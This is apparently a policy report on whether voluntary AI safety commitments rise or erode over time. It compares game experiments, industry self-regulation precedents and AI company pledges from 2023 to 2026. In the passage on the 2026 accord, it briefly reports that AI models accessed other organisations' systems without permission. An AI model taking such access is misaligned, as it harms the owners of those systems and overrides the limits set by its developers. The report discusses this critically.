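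Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time under both the 90% cap and the 60% cap, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted safer play under the 90% cap. Under the 10% cap, which the researchers added later, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The researchers ran the three versions on different dates with different mixes of nationalities, so even that gap may not be due to risk. A separate gambling task, meant to measure each person's appetite for risk, also did not predict how they played.

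The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people followed their rivals. In one of their main models, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. In the model they had planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be generally riskier than others, the link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore be two players settling into the same habits.

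The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full models. The estimates also suggest that players who had just chosen Unsafe were more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that lagging developers are more likely to compromise on safety.

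The experiment also did not include a minimum standard, so it cannot show whether one would have helped. It is relevant to whether standards erode because it suggests that one player's lapse can spread to the other even when both bear the risk themselves. Much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on outsiders, so companies have less reason to be careful than these players had.

### Language models in the same race

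In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-person race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

People also differed from one another far more than runs of the same model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. Human players appeared in all eleven, while the runs of Opus 5 all fell into two.

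The models also differed in what influenced their choices. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what both people and Sonnet 5 did next, while GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on its position in the race. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk cap was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, whereas the cap made little difference to people. Evolutionary game theory predicts a similar drop, from 99% Unsafe at the lowest cap to 2% at the highest.

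The wording of the prompt could matter more than any of this. The researchers added a description of the company's executive, ranging from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-taking raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may have done better, but the study doesn't show that they did. The study's results could matter if companies let AI agents make such decisions, but they are a poor guide to what human executives would do.

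### From participants to companies

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. In the AI race experiment, the bonus for both tasks together was at most £5. Participants also decided alone within an hour or so, while a company's board can take months and consult lawyers and investors. Feeling distrusted probably matters less to a board than to a student, but it could still matter to the engineers who do the safety work if they see a new rule as a judgement on them.

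Developers wrote many of their minimum standards themselves, which should also reduce any resentment. Experiments have produced mixed results on how much this helps. Kocher and colleagues ran a second version of their experiment in which group members chose whether to have a minimum, and generous people reduced their contributions less than when the researchers imposed one. Abraham and colleagues let half their participants vote between the low and high minimums, but voting made no real difference. They cite one earlier experiment in which a minimum chosen by the group raised contributions substantially.

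The findings about how people respond to each other probably apply better to companies, since they don't depend on hurt feelings. A company has a financial reason to stop paying for a safeguard that its competitors have dropped, and it has much more money at stake than any participant had.

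## What happened to voluntary minimums in other fields

Chemical companies, nuclear operators, credit card issuers and governments have all worked under minimum standards or published limits for years.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Large chemical companies concluded that they could not repair their reputations alone. In 1989 their trade association created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to adopt.

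*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the programme's six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to run certain programmes but not to achieve specific results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies set their own targets, assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. The association could expel members that ignored the codes, but it had never done so. One board member called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI safety frameworks have a similar weakness, since the developer usually sets the thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them.

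King and Lenox used ten years of data on 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 companies, drawn from the emissions reports that American factories have filed since 1987. Only 130 companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

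The companies that joined were dirtier than others of their size and type, and after 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members. Non-members cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than they had before the programme, while members sped up by only about 2 points. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, so the programme would have looked like a success without non-members for comparison.

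The main objection is that companies chose whether to join. If companies joined because they found pollution hard to cut, the programme may not have caused their slow progress. King and Lenox also compared each company with itself over time, and the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss a real effect. The programme may also have drawn public attention to the companies outside it and pushed them to improve, which would make members look worse.

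*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, addresses self-selection more directly by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, if local pressure forced Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care would cost Dow less, but that pressure would not directly change emissions from its Louisiana plant. The researchers can use this kind of outside pressure to compare the Louisiana plant with similar plants whose owners did not join.

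In the working paper, members' plants did no better than nonmembers', and in several versions of the analysis their toxic air pollution, adjusted for plant size, was 7–9% higher. In the version published in 2013, the estimated average increase in toxicity-weighted pollution was 15.9%, while plants in general were cutting theirs by about 4% a year. The method assumes that Dow does not carry cleaner technology from New Jersey to Louisiana, and the estimates could be wrong if it does.

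The same two researchers found that the programme did help with accidents, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), they estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate was 0.66 accidents, which would be a fall of only about 15% from the same starting point.

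The programme may have done better on accidents than on routine emissions because accidents make the news and embarrass the whole industry, while emissions attract less attention. It also seems to have protected companies from each other's mistakes. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that the harm one company's accident did to other chemical companies grew after a major industry crisis and shrank once the programme existed. That protection also gave each member less reason to worry about the others' standards.

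The association overhauled the programme in 2002. By then, laws and regulations covered about 75% of the activities in the original codes, up from 13% in 1988, so the law now required most of the voluntary minimum. From 2005, members also had to be certified by independent auditors, as critics had long wanted.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both studies compared members with non-members before and after certification was introduced. They may have missed a small benefit, and some companies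 may have improved earlier, while preparing for their first audit.

The auditors certified that a company had a system for managing its environmental and safety goals and was making progress with it, but they did not hold the company to any level of emissions. The outside auditors that AI companies promised to hire under the 2026 White House accord could have as little effect if they check only that a company has procedures and follows them.

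### Peer inspection in nuclear power

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police safety at their own plants. Membership is voluntary, but every utility with a nuclear plant belongs.

INPO inspects each plant about every two years. A team of about 20, many of them on loan from other utilities, spends two weeks at the site watching how people run, maintain and repair the plant. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and shows them every plant's grade. Around 2010, about 40% of plants had a 1 and 10 to 15% had a 3 or 4. The chief executive of a plant with a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting. A 5 means serious problems and triggers a shutdown,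 but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

In 2010 INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, or nearly $1 million for each American reactor. It paid salaries comparable to the industry's, so it could hire inspectors who knew as much as the people they inspected.

Utilities also have financial reasons to care about their grades. Their mutual insurer charges less to the plants with the best grades. It also requires a utility that leaves INPO to show how it will replace INPO's oversight, and no utility has ever left. Federal law makes reactor owners share the cost of a large accident at any plant. Devanney, a blogger on nuclear power, argues that this arrangement made the plants "the effective insurers of each other", and that utilities founded INPO once they understood this.

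American nuclear plants did improve. According to PNNL, a US national laboratory, the share of its maximum output that the average plant could supply rose by nearly 20 percentage points between 1980 and 1997, to 81.6%. Unplanned automatic shutdowns also became much rarer. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's 1994 history of the changes after Three Mile Island, treats INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. No American plant has had a comparable accident since, but such accidents are so rare that this alone is weak evidence of INPO's effect.

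Showing that INPO caused the improvement is much harder. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries almost every company usually joins such a programme at the same time, which leaves no comparison group. Khan (1998) tried to get around this in an MIT thesis, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, by building a computer model of how information flows between INPO and the utilities and linking it to an existing model of a nuclear utility. A simulation like this can show how INPO might help plants learn from each other, but it can't measure how much INPO helped.

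The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) deserves some of the credit. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, but the company's response did not satisfy it. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. When the company proposed a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO supplied the expertise and much of the pressure, but the NRC had the power to close the plant. Rees, quoted by King and Lenox, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade body, NEI, also credits a strong independent regulator, along with the utilities and INPO.

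Ownership also mattered. From the late 1990s, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared reactors before and after these sales with reactors that had not been sold, and found that safety improved. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) linked deregulation and consolidation to a 10-point rise in operating efficiency. INPO inspected both sold and unsold reactors, so its inspections can't explain why the sold ones improved more. The more likely reason is that an owner selling power at market prices loses money whenever a reactor stops, and many of the faults that stop a reactor are also safety problems.

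It is not yet clear whether new reactor companies will accept INPO's standards. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported in April that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Another hoped to join, and others said it was too early to commit. INPO said it was in contact with most of the leading companies in the new market. Meanwhile, the NRC planned to inspect existing plants less often, and its chairman justified this partly by the strength of the industry's own safety culture. If INPO works because a strong regulator backs it, its success may be encouraging the government to withdraw some of that backing.

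### Credit card limits as a meeting point

Credit card interest limits were mandatory, but they offer unusually direct evidence that rivals can settle on a published limit. Before 1978, 37 American states capped the interest that card issuers could charge, according to Demos, a policy organisation. *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion* (Knittel and Stango, 2003) examines issuers during the 1980s. Most issuers in the sample faced a state cap, and well over half charged exactly the maximum, according to an earlier version of the paper.

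Issuers can end up at the maximum for two reasons. Suppose the cap is 18%. If lending is so expensive that issuers would otherwise charge 20%, the cap keeps them at 18%. If competition would bring the rate to 15%, an issuer charging 18% would lose customers unless its rivals charged 18% too. Economists call it *tacit collusion* when rivals keep prices high together without an explicit agreement. Knittel and Stango used a statistical model to distinguish the two cases, and concluded that tacit collusion was prevalent in the early 1980s.

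A cap makes tacit collusion easier by helping issuers coordinate. Every issuer would earn more if they all charged a high rate, but antitrust law forbids them to agree on one. Without talking, they might guess 16%, 17% or 17.5%, and the issuer with the lowest rate would take customers from the rest. A published limit of 18% gives them an obvious number to choose, which economists call a *focal point*.

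The arrangement weakened as the market became national. In 1978 the Supreme Court let national banks charge customers in other states any interest rate allowed in the bank's home state. By June 1981 Citibank had a subsidiary in South Dakota, which had no limit on rates. An issuer then had to worry about banks all over the country, and it could infer little from the local cap about what they would charge.

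The study's main weakness is that nobody could observe what issuers would have charged without a cap. The result depends on a model's estimate of that rate. Interest rates in general were very high in the early 1980s, so many caps probably did hold prices down, and the model has to identify those cases correctly.

A safety minimum could coordinate AI developers in a similar way if customers reward safety. Each developer would then be tempted to outdo the others on safety, but they would all earn more if everybody stopped at the same level. Developers could use a published minimum to settle on that level without discussing it. If customers don't reward safety, each developer would save money by doing less whatever its rivals did, so a minimum could only keep their safety efforts higher than they would otherwise be.

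Safety is also harder to coordinate than price, because developers can't look up each other's safety effort the way banks can look up each other's interest rates. Developers are also free to exceed a safety minimum, as most of the generous players in the Beijing experiment continued to do, whereas banks cannot legally charge more than the cap. So although the credit card study shows that rivals can settle at a published limit, it gives little reason to expect AI developers to do the same.

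### Climate pledges under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 comes closest to a written rule that voluntary commitments must get stronger over time. Each country sets its own climate pledge, and each new pledge "will represent a progression beyond" the last one. Countries judge for themselves what counts as a progression. A committee can look into failures to comply, but it cannot punish countries for them.

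Most countries made their first pledges around 2015 and updated them in 2020 or 2021. The next round, with targets for 2035, was due in 2025, but by the end of September 2025 only about 60 of the nearly 200 parties had submitted or announced new targets.

The UN Environment Programme estimated in November 2025 that the world would warm by 2.3–2.5°C this century if countries fully carried out their pledges, down from its estimate of 2.6–2.8°C a year earlier. However, changes in method accounted for about 0.1°C of the improvement, and the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, which took effect in January 2026, was expected to cancel about another 0.1°C. The new pledges themselves had little effect on the estimate. Under the policies already in place, warming would reach 2.8°C, so countries were also falling short of their pledges.

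Progress since 2015 looks better, because projections then were for 3–3.5°C of warming. But we can't observe what would have happened without the Paris Agreement, and solar panels and batteries would probably have become cheaper anyway. Governments may also have started with modest pledges to leave themselves room to improve, which would be an example of the ratchet effect.

A pledge can also weaken while its stated target stays the same. In 2020 Brazil kept its target of cutting emissions by 43% from their 2005 level, but it raised its estimate of the 2005 level. The same percentage therefore allowed more emissions in 2030. Brazil restored its earlier level of ambition in 2023.

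### Which features went with rising standards

The table splits Responsible Care into the periods before and after compulsory certification.

| Case | Who checked | Penalty | Cost of another member's failure | Public authority behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care to 2004 | mostly the company itself | expulsion, never used in the 1990s | damaged reputation | environmental regulators | no better on pollution, probably fewer accidents |
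| Responsible Care from 2005 | outside auditors | loss of certification | damaged reputation | environmental regulators | no measurable further change |
| INPO | inspectors from INPO and other utilities | peer pressure and higher premiums | shared liability and damaged reputation | NRC, which can close plants | large improvement, cause uncertain |
| Credit card caps | state authorities | legal penalties | none | state law | many issuers at the limit |
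| Paris Agreement | each government, with international review | none | more warming for everyone | none | pledges rose slowly |

INPO is the case with the clearest improvement, and it had expert inspection, real penalties, shared liability and a regulator that could step in. Because it had all four, nobody can tell which of them mattered. INPO also had few members, and regulated prices protected them from competition for most of its early history, as King and Lenox note. There are few frontier AI developers too, but they compete fiercely for customers, staff and investment.

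Outside inspection may do little without the other features. When the association added certification to Responsible Care, emissions did not measurably change. INPO's inspectors examined how people ran a plant, which may be why they had more influence than auditors who certified a management system.

Having a regulator that can step in is not enough either. American environmental regulators had that power throughout the Responsible Care programme. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission started a voluntary programme that let large investment banks assess much of their own risk. The commission's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had failed to prepare for a fall in house prices. A regulator probably has little effect unless it knows what is happening inside companies and is willing to act on it.

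In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King draws on a wider range of programmes and argues that the effective ones use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, have clear and impartial checks, and give members a forum for writing new rules. INPO fits this description well, though programmes that work may also find it easier to attract strong members and keep up strict inspections.

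These four cases are too few and too different to estimate how often voluntary minimums rise, but they can help disprove general claims. Responsible Care shows that companies can adopt a common standard, and later submit to audits, yet still pollute at least as much as companies outside it. INPO shows that demanding voluntary oversight can last for decades, at least among companies that would all pay for one member's accident. If one AI developer caused a disaster, the others would probably also suffer from lost trust and stricter laws, but AI developers have no counterpart to the nuclear industry's shared liability or to an insurer that charges careless companies more.

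## Whether companies kept their pledges to governments

AI companies have made three main sets of safety promises to governments: to the Biden White House in 2023, at the Seoul summit in 2024 and to the Trump White House in 2026. The first two had no official procedure for checking compliance, so outsiders have had to judge it mostly from what the companies publish.

### The White House pledges of 2023

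Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. Each promised to attack its own models to find dangerous behaviour (*red-teaming*), to share information about risks with other companies and governments, to protect its model weights, and to reward outsiders who find flaws. Each also promised to help users recognise AI-made sound and images, to report publicly on what its models can and cannot do, to research risks to society, and to support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

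Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not explained how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could find a serious problem and release the model anyway without clearly breaking the red-teaming pledge. The July version also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company behind the leaders might never build a model it applied to. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best, so it applied to those companies too.

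In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) audited all sixteen signatories. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so the vague wording of the pledges left a lot of room for interpretation. The whole team settled the disagreements by discussion.

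The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (both 66.7%). Nine companies scored between 36.7% and 53.3%. Apple scored 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
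| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4% |
| All other companies | 10 | 40.7% |

The first signatories scored higher than the second group, but probably not because they signed earlier. Six of the seven belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, as low as any company in the September group. Forum members may have more staff to write the kind of documents that score well in the audit. They also usually got the point for sharing information about risks because of their membership, but one point accounts for only 3 percentage points of the 34-point gap.

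Companies scored highest on marking AI-made content, with an average of 92%. Half of them make no audio or image models and mostly passed without having to do anything. The eight that do make them still averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, and the best three, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, scored 66.7%. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but it can't be more than 20.8% with eleven zeros and no score above 66.7%.) The companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero.

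Companies more often met an indicator when doing so took little effort or served their own interests. All sixteen reported what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. All sixteen had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, which counted as joining a forum for sharing information. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the institute examine their models directly.

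The audit's main limit is that it counts only public evidence, and most of the pledges did not require companies to publish any. A zero can mean a company did nothing or did the work without disclosing it publicly. Companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements private, so they may protect their model weights better than their scores suggest. A reward for reporting flaws, however, works only if people know about it, so a zero there probably means the company offered none for its AI systems.

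Wang and colleagues compare their results with a 2024 *MIT Technology Review* article by Melissa Heikkilä, which relied on self-reports from six of the seven original signatories. Heikkilä found more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information and outside reporting of flaws. Her findings largely match the audit's.

Some of the scores are probably too high, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

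The audit also measured the companies only once, so it provides little evidence on whether the pledges raised standards. It can't separate what companies did because of the pledges from what they would have done anyway. Scores were capped at 30 points, so they can't show whether any company did more than it had promised, or whether the pledges became the limit of effort. But no company had public evidence that it had kept every pledge, and most lacked it for many pledges. As far as outsiders could tell, the pledges had not become a common minimum in practice.

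### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024 sixteen companies signed a second set of promises at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted. They included several from outside the United States, such as Mistral in France, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu in China. According to the copy of the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies reaffirmed the practices from the 2023 pledges and then made new promises about severe risks. Each company would:

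- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced it, and explain how it had chosen them;
- describe the safeguards that would keep risks below those thresholds, and monitor how close its models were to crossing them;
- not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards could keep the risks below the thresholds;
- publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

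The third promise is a pause commitment, which few companies had made before. But each company chose its own thresholds, judged whether a model had crossed them and decided whether its safeguards were good enough. It could also change its approach later, as long as it publicly explained why.

Four more companies joined later. METR names the twelve signatories that have published a framework, and its index of company policies accounts for the other eight.

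| | Original sixteen | Four that joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something else | IBM, Samsung | none |
| Published no framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | two companies |

Even a published framework may lack what the company promised at Seoul. When METR compared the twelve in December 2025, it found capability thresholds in all but three, those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. Only six companies also had conditions for halting both release and development: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. This count may be a little strict, because the Seoul text also allows thresholds based on other measures, such as estimates of risk. Even so, fewer than a third of the twenty signatories clearly had in writing what they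 had all promised. Two months later, Anthropic removed its pause commitment.

Shortly after the Paris deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, similarly found that most of the original sixteen had not fully kept the promise, including Mistral, Meta and xAI. Meta had published a framework by then, so the Midas Project was judging what the documents contained as well as whether they existed.

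The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced at the end of the Seoul summit that 27 countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI helping people build biological and chemical weapons. These would have replaced the private judgements of twenty companies with one public standard. The Paris summit did not produce the thresholds. Its declaration was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable, and neither the United States nor Britain signed it.

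### Whether frameworks spread by example or by deadline

Publication dates offer a rough test of whether there was a race to the top. If companies were copying a leader, its closest rivals should have followed first and the rest gradually afterwards, whereas companies responding to their promise to governments should have published around the deadline.

The first few frameworks are consistent with companies copying one another. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. No deadline required them to publish, though all three had signed the White House pledges and METR was already promoting such frameworks.

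The timing of most other frameworks fits the deadline better. METR had only three to study when it first compared frameworks in August 2024, almost a year after Anthropic published its own. The other nine companies all published theirs after the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so in February 2025, within days of the Paris summit.

Critics of the race to the top emphasize Meta's timing. Meta published 17 months after Anthropic, in an industry where companies release new models every few months. If Anthropic's example had been the main influence, Meta would have had little reason to wait until the week before the summit.

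A defender can reply that no company had a framework before September 2023 and twelve have one now. Anthropic's example may also have influenced other companies through governments, since the commitments in the Seoul text are much the same as those in the early frameworks: thresholds, safeguards, and a halt if the safeguards fall short. On this account, the leading companies showed that writing a framework could be done, and governments then persuaded others to write one. The dates fit this account, but they don't establish whether governments would have asked for something similar without the early frameworks.

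Despite the deadline, six of the original sixteen companies have never published a framework, although two of them, IBM and Samsung, published something else. None of the six has suffered obvious consequences. METR counted twelve frameworks in December 2025 and its index still lists twelve, so frameworks seem to have stopped spreading among the signatories. The companies most likely to copy a good example or meet an unenforced deadline have probably already done so.

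### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reported that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but that their companies did not sign it. Both companies had signed the 2023 and 2024 pledges.

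The accord fits on one page and has four parts, which Mascellino describes in some detail:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developers intend, during training as well as after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and should also stop models from hacking into systems or using them in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
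- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Recent incidents prompted the wording about hacking. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. The chemical and nuclear industries also adopted new standards after accidents that embarrassed every company in the field, so minimum standards may rise more because of bad news than because a leading company sets a good example.

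Much of the rest of the accord was not new. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had previously promised to. The experiments with low minimums suggest that a minimum close to what people already do will change little.

The accord is also hard to explain with the theory that companies act voluntarily to prevent a law. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described it as a stopgap while Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, companies that see almost no chance of a law make no effort to prevent one. Perhaps the executives thought a law was more likely than it looked, since the accord says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into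 law eventually. They may also have been responding to lawsuits and public alarm, which don't depend on Congress.

At first the accord had no dates. A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, took charge of following it up. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported in October that the force had told companies to report incidents. On 3 December the force and the six companies agreed on a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

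| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt internal minimum standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is keeping to the accord |

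These promises are easier to check than those of 2023. An outsider can't easily tell whether a company has done enough to "advance privacy", but can ask whether it has hired an auditor and who the auditor is. The last promise, about the board meeting, is weaker than the others. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" hold the meeting, so they could fail to hold it without breaking the promise.

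The timetable requires a company to hire an auditor by the end of December, but it sets no deadline for finishing the audit or publishing any findings. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties for missed deadlines, and its main sanction so far is embarrassment.

### Whether each pledge started above the last

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
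| Companies | 16 | 20 | 6 |
| Testing | red-teaming inside and outside the company | risk assessment before release and, where appropriate, during training | monitoring during training and after release |
| Outside review | outside red-teaming and rewards for finding flaws | account taken of outside evaluations "as appropriate" | independent auditor who assesses the company's controls |
| Thresholds | none | each company sets its own | none |
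| Pause | none | no development or release if risks stay above the thresholds | none |
| Public reporting | models' abilities, limits and safety tests | a framework and how the company applies it | no date for publishing audit findings |
| Enforcement | none | none | none, though a task force follows up |

The Seoul commitments went further than the White House pledges. They repeated the earlier practices, added thresholds and a commitment to pause, and had more signatories. If companies had kept them in full, this would have been a case of voluntary standards rising over time.

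The 2026 accord is stronger than the earlier pledges on some points and weaker on others. Its audit requirement is the strongest outside review in any of the three. Auditors who assess whether controls work should learn more than Responsible Care's auditors, who confirmed that a company had a management system. But the accord has no thresholds and no commitment to pause, so a company could monitor a dangerous model carefully, have the monitoring audited, and still release the model.

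The accord did not cancel the earlier pledges. Five of its six signatories have signed all three, and xAI has signed the last two, so on paper the companies' obligations have only grown. But each company carries out its Seoul promises through its own framework, which it can rewrite. The minimum standard therefore depends on how companies change their frameworks as well as on what they sign next.

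Part of the drop from twenty companies to six may be an improvement rather than a retreat. Wang and colleagues recommended aiming commitments at the companies they suit, because some 2023 signatories mostly didn't develop models and had few weights to protect. A shorter list of frontier developers is consistent with that advice, but the advice doesn't explain the absence of Microsoft and Amazon, two of the six best performers in the audit.

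Needing every company's agreement may also keep a common standard low. According to the reports that Stan cites, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the accord and circulated the draft. He described it as one that "the whole industry could come to". In the climate experiment, where the lowest proposal in each group became the minimum, groups agreed on something each member could accept. A text that competing companies must all sign is likely to be limited in a similar way. This is only a guess about why the accord has no thresholds, because nobody outside the negotiations knows whether anyone proposed a stronger version.

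Under the December timetable, each company appears to write its own minimum internal standards, so the industry could end up with six different sets. The accord also commits the companies to meet regularly to establish common standards and best practices. In 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that might take on this work. A single written minimum would let auditors judge all six companies against the same requirements and would make any later weakening easier to see.

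## Commitments compared line by line across versions of the frameworks

If voluntary standards rise over time, later versions of a company's safety framework should commit it to more than earlier ones. Zhu tested this in September 2026 by following individual commitments from one version to the next.

### How the study worked

Zhu collected every public version of the frameworks of the twelve developers that have one, 43 files in all, including several that a company had replaced without changing the version number. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia had never issued a second labelled version, so the comparison covers the other seven developers. They had made 19 revisions, and Zhu traced 12 of them. Five of the seven revisions left out were Anthropic's, and for those five the company had published a redline, a copy with every edit marked.

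A commitment, in this study, is any statement that the company will, intends to or may do something. Zhu looked for each old commitment's counterpart in the new version and gave it one of these codes:

- retained, if nothing material changed;
- strengthened;
- weakened;
- removed;
- relocated, if it survived only in another company document or among non-binding recommendations.

Zhu counted a commitment as added if it had no counterpart in the old version, and as weakened if a change made it stronger in one way and weaker in another. The 710 coded commitments include a separate entry for each revision a commitment went through.

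A Claude model made the first pass of the coding, and Zhu then checked about a third of the rows individually and a small sample of the rest. To test reliability, Zhu ran the model three more times and compared the results using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The runs scored at least 0.90 on whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty rows and scored 0.92 against the final codes.

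Agreement was much lower on whether the company had announced a change. The two other models scored about 0.6 on this question, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff considers the minimum for tentative conclusions.

Zhu was the only human coder, and also wrote the rules and settled the disputes. The models all belong to one Anthropic family, so they may make the same mistakes. Anthropic is also one of the companies in the study, although the results are not favorable to it.

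### Weakened commitments and new ones

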